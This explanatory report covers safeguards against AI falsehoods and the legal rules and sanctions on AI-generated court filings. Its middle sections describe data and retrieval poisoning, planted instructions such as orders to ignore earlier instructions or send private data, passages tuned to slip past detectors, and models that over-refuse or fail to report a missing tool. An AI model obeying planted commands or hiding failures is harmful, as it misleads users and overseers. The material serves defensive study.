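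Training a model on correct information after a falsehood has been planted can leave other damage behind. Alber's team tried three remedies on its poisoned models: adding an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, putting the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts in the prompt, and fine-tuning one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. These models hadn't been trained to follow instructions or use added documents, so the first two remedies might work better in a commercial chatbot.

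### Ranking and comparing retrieved pages

A system that retrieves documents can rank reliable sites higher, as Google and OpenAI say they try to do, or leave out low-rated sites, as NewsGuard's chatbot does. It can also compare the pages with each other. Giri and colleagues describe one method that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits how much a single bad page can affect the result. Another method discards suspicious passages before the model reads them.

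Comparison fails when the pages aren't independent, as with the three copied reports of Corvane's fine, and it is impossible when a search finds only one page on a subject. It also requires running the model several times for every question, once for each passage.

### Screening passages for planted text

Giri and colleagues, at Tampere University in Finland, built an "evaluation agent" that examines the retrieved documents and the answer, then gives them a joint score called the Trust Index:

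T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F measures how strongly the documents support the answer, C measures how well they agree, and P is the estimated probability that they contain planted text. The software calculates P from five signals: phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, odd formatting, contradictions between the two halves of a document, contradictions between documents, and a document whose content is unlike the others. It calculates P and C before the model answers and F afterwards. A score below 0.5 counts as a warning.

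P can lower the score by at most 0.25, so a good F and C could hide documents that are almost certainly poisoned. When P exceeds 0.7, the software therefore multiplies T by

1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7)/0.3.

If T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.73 and the score falls to 0.43, which triggers a warning. With this adjustment, the agent caught six of the 15 poisoned cases in its main test; it would have caught two without it.

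That test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Llama 3.3 70B answered 50 questions using clean documents, then answered them again after the researchers altered about 30% of the documents.

| | Agent gave a warning | Agent gave no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Clean | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, here 6 out of 6, or 100%. Recall is the share of poisoned cases that the agent caught, 6 out of 15, or 40%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, (6 + 85)/100, or 91%, which is only six percentage points more than software that trusted everything would have scored.

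The main test mixed four kinds of alteration. The team also tested each kind separately.

| Alteration to the document | Caught, out of 15 | False alarms, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to the model | 15 | 1 |
| Adds a sentence contradicting the rest | 8 | 1 |
| Adds false qualifications or hedging | 3 | 0 |
| Swaps a name or number | 0 | 0 |

Swapping a name leaves nothing unusual in the text for the software to detect. If someone took a genuine report of another ferry company's fine and replaced the name with Corvane, every sentence would still read naturally. Giri and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the scoring would fix this and that the agent would need an outside source of facts. The counts slightly understate the agent's performance because they include cases in which the search never returned the altered document.

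The agent did worse outside its main setting. With Qwen 3.5 35B writing the answers, it raised 21 to 23 false alarms on the 85 clean cases, and its accuracy fell to 71%. Qwen's answers contain more hedging, and an opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowers F even when the answer is right. Setting a separate warning threshold for each model helped. On FEVER, a set of fact-checking claims, accuracy was 73%. Both scores are below the 85% that trusting everything would achieve. The checks added about 15 seconds to each answer, though the team expects faster hardware to cut this to under two seconds.

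In a test on 40 rules for writing secure software, the agent caught seven of 12 swapped names and values, but none of the contradictions or subtle changes. It also raised 17 false alarms on 68 clean cases.

Precision also depends on how common poisoning is. No false alarms in 85 clean cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if a service answered 100,000 questions, 100 of them from poisoned documents, the agent with 40% recall would catch 40 of those 100 and raise 999 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in 25 would be correct.

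### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

Alber's team wanted a check that didn't depend on the poisoned model or on how the text looked, so it used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relationship between them, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The team chose BIOS, a medical graph that links conditions, drugs and procedures and was compiled from PubMed by an algorithm. The team's trimmed version held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.

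If a model writes "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", GPT-4 first splits the claim into three parts, (aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke). A second, much smaller model then finds the entries in the graph closest in meaning to each part, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma", though exact matches take priority. The closest relationship here is "may treat", so the software looks for (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke) and doesn't find it. A missing relationship normally counts as false, but the software has also detected the word "not", so it reverses the result and accepts the sentence. Without this step, it would have rejected a true and important warning.

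According to Alber and colleagues, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The supplement gives a precision of 80.3%, which fits this formula. (The 81.3% in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* doesn't, and may be a figure for single claims copied by mistake.)

The supplement also reports an accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the published scores imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful, and that the screen caught 657 of these but also flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless ones (56%). The headline score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every passage would have produced an F1 of 83%. In ordinary use, where most medical answers are presumably not harmful, most of the warnings would be false.

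Most of the errors seem to come from true statements that are missing from the graph or worded differently there, rather than from extracting claims from the text. Judged claim by claim, F1 was 80.5% when GPT-4 extracted the claims and 83.3% when the team extracted them manually. It rose to 99.3% when the team replaced claims from real prose with claims from the graph itself and scrambled versions of them.

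A sparse graph makes this worse. The team tried a graph from the US National Institutes of Health that mostly links synonyms and has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. Recall rose to 94.5%, but only because the screen flagged nearly everything. Any graph will also lack a treatment doctors adopted last month. The three-part format has no obvious place for a dose, so an answer could name the right drug in a dangerous amount and still pass.

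The graph itself can contain errors. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether someone could use a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical papers. An algorithm could extract a nonexistent relationship from a paper like the journal article that cited bixonimania.

### Checking that a source supports the sentence

In the lawsuits over AI Overviews, Google's system had linked to pages that didn't contain its claims. Software can look for this mismatch by estimating whether the cited passage supports the AI's sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Giri's agent calculates F this way. Other tools break an answer into single facts and check each against a source.

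The estimates are rough. The model Giri's team used gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and passages on another subject, so the team ignored that score and counted only support. When the documents were bare claims of 8 to 12 words, about 70% of the results were inconclusive.

If a chatbot cites the inspectors' notice for the £40,000 fine, a support check should catch the error, because the notice mentions no fine. If the chatbot cites the blog that invented the fine, the sentence passes. The check can find claims that a model distorted or made up, but not claims copied faithfully from a false page. In the Tampere test, the check alone caught none of the 15 poisoned cases. Giri and colleagues make the same criticism of RAGAS and ARES, two standard tools for evaluating retrieval systems, which measure whether an answer matches the retrieved documents but not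 whether those documents are sound.

Court opinions are harder, because the software has to recognise whether a supporting passage gives the judge's own view or an argument the judge went on to reject.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it gives every possible answer a low probability. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this training: models can refuse questions they could have answered, and the training hides gaps in their knowledge without filling them. The training also can't help much with falsehoods that a model has learned or retrieved, because the model may give those a high probability.

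The wide range of guessing rates suggests that companies make different choices here, and a company's choice can change between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without search. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

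OpenAI measures factual errors using past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated the reported ones less often. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. In another test, the company gave models a task that needed a search tool, but the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention the problem.

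Liu and colleagues instead propose teaching models the facts they get wrong. In their example, a training set describes Brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times as often as it describes Brand B's as blue, and the model learns that shoes are red. They ask a model to complete a fact, collect its most probable wrong answers, and train it to prefer the true one. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, from 16.3% to 48.6%. Ordinary further training raised it to 38.5%. More than half of the answers were still wrong, and the method requires someone to supply the list of true facts.

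### Attacks designed around a safeguard

Most of these tests used falsehoods that were not designed to get past the safeguard. Giri's team altered its documents by fixed rules and suggested that later work test passages optimised to deceive. Someone who knows how a screen detects falsehoods can write ones it will miss, so a detection rate from a fixed test is likely to fall once people have a reason to beat the screen.

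OpenAI's tests of resistance to planted instructions give some idea of the size of this effect. On the company's own automated attacks, Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks it selected. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The two tests differ in more than the number of attempts, but a model that resists nearly all individual attacks can still fail when an attacker keeps trying.

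These attacks hide commands in a web page, such as an order to send someone private data. A model can learn to ignore commands in a page it should only read, but it can't ignore the page's factual statements in the same way, because it fetched the page to get them.

### False alarms, new events and the choice of sources

Even a correct warning takes up a reviewer's time or makes the system withhold an answer. If most warnings are false, reviewers may start to dismiss them all. Making a screen less sensitive reduces the false alarms but lets more falsehoods through.

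Nearly all of these safeguards compare a statement with something already known, so they are weakest on recent events. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in June, so its training could not help it judge a claim about August. Comparing sources can also penalise the first accurate report. If one local newspaper correctly reports that a ferry company overloaded its boats, a system that waits for agreement will leave the story out until other outlets repeat it, and they may only be copying the newspaper.

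Someone also has to decide which sources count as reliable. OpenAI already uses a government list of piracy markets, compiled by the US Trade Representative, as one signal when deciding which websites to exclude from its training data for persistent copyright infringement. A similar list for accuracy would give whoever compiled it influence over every answer. An outlet just below the cut-off would not appear in those answers, and most readers would never know it was missing. Mistakes in the list would also spread to every system that used it.

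## Rules and checks in courts and law firms

A lawyer who files a false statement is responsible for it, whatever safeguards the AI tool had. Courts could enforce this without new rules, because they already required lawyers to check what they file.

### What a signature vouches for

In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. By presenting it to the court, the signer certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims, and that their factual claims have evidence or probably will after investigation. A brief breaks this promise if it cites an invented precedent or repeats a chatbot's invented fine against Corvane Ferries.

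Because the inquiry only has to be reasonable, an honest mistake doesn't always break the rule. A lawyer could study a difficult opinion carefully and still misread it. Citing a nonexistent case is much harder to excuse, since checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes. How the error arose may not matter. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a federal appeals court publicly admonished a lawyer in March 2026 for citing three nonexistent cases but didn't decide whether AI had produced them.

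Rule 11 limits penalties to what is needed to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. It also makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Appeals courts and state courts have similar rules, and judges have inherent power to discipline lawyers who appear before them.

The English High Court took a similar position in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it decided together with another case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI legal research, in which 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. It referred both lawyers to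 their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

### Disclosure and certification

Some judges required more than a lawyer's signature on a filing. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued one of the first standing orders (orders that apply to every case before a particular judge) on AI. It required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

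A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court that they used AI, and a certification rule requires them to vouch for the result. Judges can also impose either requirement on one person. In April 2025, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, denied a self-represented man's motion because it cited false authorities. Her *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) required him to attach a sworn statement to any later filing he prepared with generative AI, disclosing that he had used it, as Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025) reports.

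Disclosing AI use can prompt a judge to look more closely at a filing, but a filing with an honest disclosure can still contain a false citation, and the filers most likely to cause trouble may not disclose their AI use. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration appeal, a lawyer told the court three times that AI "was not used" before saying it was possible that it had been. Other filers may not know what to disclose. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a New York lawyer who admitted using AI for research couldn't recall which tool.

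Florida has replaced its regional courts' AI requirements with a single statewide rule. Several of those courts had required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, each in its own way. The Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule on signatures in *In re* (2026), case SC2026-0673. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A companion order bars Florida courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Both took effect on 15 June 2026, and the court accepted comments on the amendment until 11 August.

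The new clause is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Florida's signers promise only "to the best of" their knowledge that a filing has good grounds, but their promise about authorities has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, a signer who carefully checked 40 citations but missed one fake has still made a false representation. Judges don't have to punish the signer, and they must hear from the signer before they do. The clause is less clear about a real case that doesn't support the argument, because "accurately cited" could refer to what the case decided or only to its name and number.

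The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but rejected it, saying existing rules were sufficient. Some courts impose extra duties only on people who have already made errors. Charlotin's database lists a federal case in Georgia where a lawyer must swear with every filing that he has personally checked its citations and quotations. In a Montana case, the judge told a self-represented man to file conventional hard copies of every authority he cited. A conventional source matters because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied "copies" that ChatGPT had written.

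### AI output as evidence

Evidence rules determine whether a jury may hear an AI system's conclusions. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the side calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. That requirement doesn't cover witnesses who aren't experts. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that no evidence rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

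In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether such evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that prosecutors were already presenting AI output without an expert.

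The committee then redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. A court would presumably exclude a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime unless someone had measured how often such opinions are right.

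The redraft is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study it further, and in June its parent committee also declined to act, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether any rule was needed. Officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

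The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Someone who claimed that a recording was fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee thinks the rule isn't needed yet, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with the issue (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). That could mean deepfakes are rare in court or that few people notice them.

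### How severe the penalties are

Penalties for false citations range from a warning to the loss of a case. The table shows American examples from Vaquill, UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, and Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* and *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

| Date of latest order | Case or court | Penalty |
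|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court | $2,500 |
| March 2026 | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, federal appeals court | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus opponents' fees and double costs |
| March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $110,204 across two lawyers; clients' claims dismissed |
| March 2026 | *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, Alabama | More than $55,000 in opponents' fees; referral to the state bar |
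| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension for two lawyers |
| October 2026 | *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York | Nearly $39,000 in fees, after case-ending sanctions in February |
| November 2026 | Federal court in Delaware | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers |

Most of the money in the largest awards goes to opponents for the time they spent exposing the errors. In *Couvrette*, the penalty was $15,500, made up of $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for false quotations attributed to each of eight real authorities. The other $94,704 was for fees.

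In *Heimkes*, the judge recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The lawyer must also file the judge's opinion in every case he appears in for a year. In *Flycatcher*, the judge penalised the client too, ending a trademark case by ruling against the defendant company because its lawyer "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes" (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*).

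What lawyers do after someone finds the error often affects the penalty. The *Fletcher* court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers removed the fake citations but kept the statements of law that depended on them, which the judge called a "coverup".

Courts are less consistent about lawyers who sign a filing that someone else wrote. In the Delaware case, the judge found that the local lawyer had also broken conduct rules but didn't fine him, after he said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it. In *Withers*, the Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented authorities, the judge also fined two local lawyers who hadn't drafted the filings $1,000 each. Supervisors can also be liable. In April 2026, a California lawyer had to pay $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague,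 according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

### Whether penalties deter

Several judges doubt that small fines work. In 2025 an Alabama judge found that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers, and removed three from a case instead. The *Whiting* court wrote in 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts catch half of those, a lawyer who skips the check is penalised for one brief in 40 on average. Checking is then cheaper only if the penalty exceeds 40 × $900 = $36,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the damage to the lawyer's reputation and client. It also applies only to lawyers who weigh the risk, and some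 don't realise that the tool invents cases.

The main evidence against deterrence is that cases keep coming. Vaquill's count of American decisions involving a lawyer had reached 361 for 2026 by early October, up from 207 in all of 2025. But the number of decisions depends on several things:

decisions = lawyers' filings × share prepared with AI × share of those with errors left in × share of errors that courts catch and report.

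Penalties are meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 466 decisions over a full year, or 2.25 times the 2025 total. If AI use had doubled and courts had become 50% better at catching errors, decisions would have tripled at a constant error rate, so an increase of only 2.25 times would mean the error rate had fallen by a quarter. If AI use had instead grown by 50% and detection had stayed the same, the error rate would have risen by half. Nobody has measured AI use and detection well enough to choose between these two explanations.

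Penalties also come months after the filings they punish. The Delaware lawyers fined in November 2026 filed their brief in 2025. Many of the 2026 decisions therefore concern filings written before the largest penalties, so those penalties could not have deterred the lawyers.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to take a random sample of lawyers' filings, sort them by filing date, and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. The resulting error rate wouldn't depend on how alert judges are. Researchers would also need to estimate how many of the filings involved AI, then compare courts that increased penalties with similar courts that didn't. If errors fell further in the courts that increased penalties, better AI models would be unlikely to explain the difference, because lawyers in both groups have access to the same tools.

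*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers examined 127,518 civil complaints filed between 2020 and 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. Those complaints provide some suitable text, but a sample of briefs would be more useful because complaints, which open lawsuits, often cite few precedents.

Researchers could also follow lawyers after a first error to see whether those who were fined repeat it less often than those who were only warned. They would have to compare similar cases, because judges tend to fine the worse offenders. Individual repeat offenses show that a penalty can fail, but they prove little about the average effect of penalties. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a Chicago lawyer whose brief led to nearly $60,000 in sanctions in December 2025. Another court had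 already sanctioned the lawyer over at least 12 invalid citations.

### How to check a citation

The first step in properly checking a citation is to find the case in a legal database or on the court's website. The names, court, date and citation must all match the same document, because an invented case name can appear with the volume and page number of a real case. A chatbot's confirmation doesn't count as a check, since ChatGPT told one of the *Mata* lawyers that *Varghese*, an invented case, was real.

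Next, the checker searches the opinion for the quoted words. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cited cases were real. The lawyer had run his drafts through several AI platforms to look for errors. If the words appear in the opinion, the checker must also confirm that they are the court's own.

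The checker then reads enough of the decision to establish what the court decided, on which facts, and whether that supports the sentence in the brief. This step takes the longest and is the hardest to automate. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used an AI tool made for legal research, and his briefs misstated what two cases had decided, although every case they cited existed.

Finally, the checker looks for later decisions or statutes that changed the law. Warning flags in legal databases help, but a flag may concern a part of the decision that the brief doesn't rely on, so someone has to read the later case too. The checker must also confirm that the decision has as much authority as the brief gives it. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a lawyer presented a trial court's decision as one from a federal appeals court, whose rulings bind the trial courts below it.

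Software can do much of the work of finding cases and matching quotations. Charlotin built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, and posts some of its reports in his database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a court warned a self-represented man about AI without establishing whether his brief contained anything false. PelAIkan found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in the brief. The tool can therefore find errors that a court didn't identify, but one case isn't enough to establish its error rate. A checker can also wrongly flag a real decision that its database lacks, such as one from a state trial court.

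For the last two steps, software can suggest things to check, such as a passage that seems to contradict the brief or a later case that overturned the decision. A person still has to decide whether the reasoning applies and, if a citation turns out to be false, reconsider the argument it supported.

### How a firm's AI policy failed

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer corrected his citations but not the argument. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and shorten a brief. He left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

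In January 2026, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version without the quotation marks, but it still contained the false descriptions of the cases. In his first letter to the court, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

Vice Chancellor Will, the judge who had ordered the self-represented man to disclose his AI use, fined the lawyer $2,500 in a letter opinion dated 13 November 2026. His firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, didn't share responsibility because Will treated its AI policy and training as exceptional circumstances under the court's own Rule 11. According to Brinsa, the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness since July 2025, and more than 200 employees had completed its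 AI ethics training. Will saw no point in ordering the lawyer to take more training, because he had already completed several courses and helped lead the firm's training.

The policy required the right check, but nothing prevented the lawyer from filing without doing it. Delegating the work also made it easier for him to assume that someone else had read the cases. A firm could refuse to file a brief until a named lawyer had recorded opening each authority and comparing it with the brief. A careless lawyer could still record checks without doing them, but it would be harder to blame a paralegal afterwards.

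Other courts have been less lenient towards firms with similar policies. A New York lawyer admitted in 2026 to breaking his firm's rule requiring personal review. The appeals court fined him $8,000 and the firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). In the Chicago case, the firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", but the firm still had to pay $49,500, and the lawyer had to pay $10,000.

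Will's approach gives firms a reason to write policies and train their staff. Holding firms liable even when they have a policy gives them a stronger reason to enforce it, but also penalises firms whose lawyers ignore reasonable instructions. A court could take a middle course by excusing a firm only if it can show that it regularly checked whether its lawyers followed the policy.
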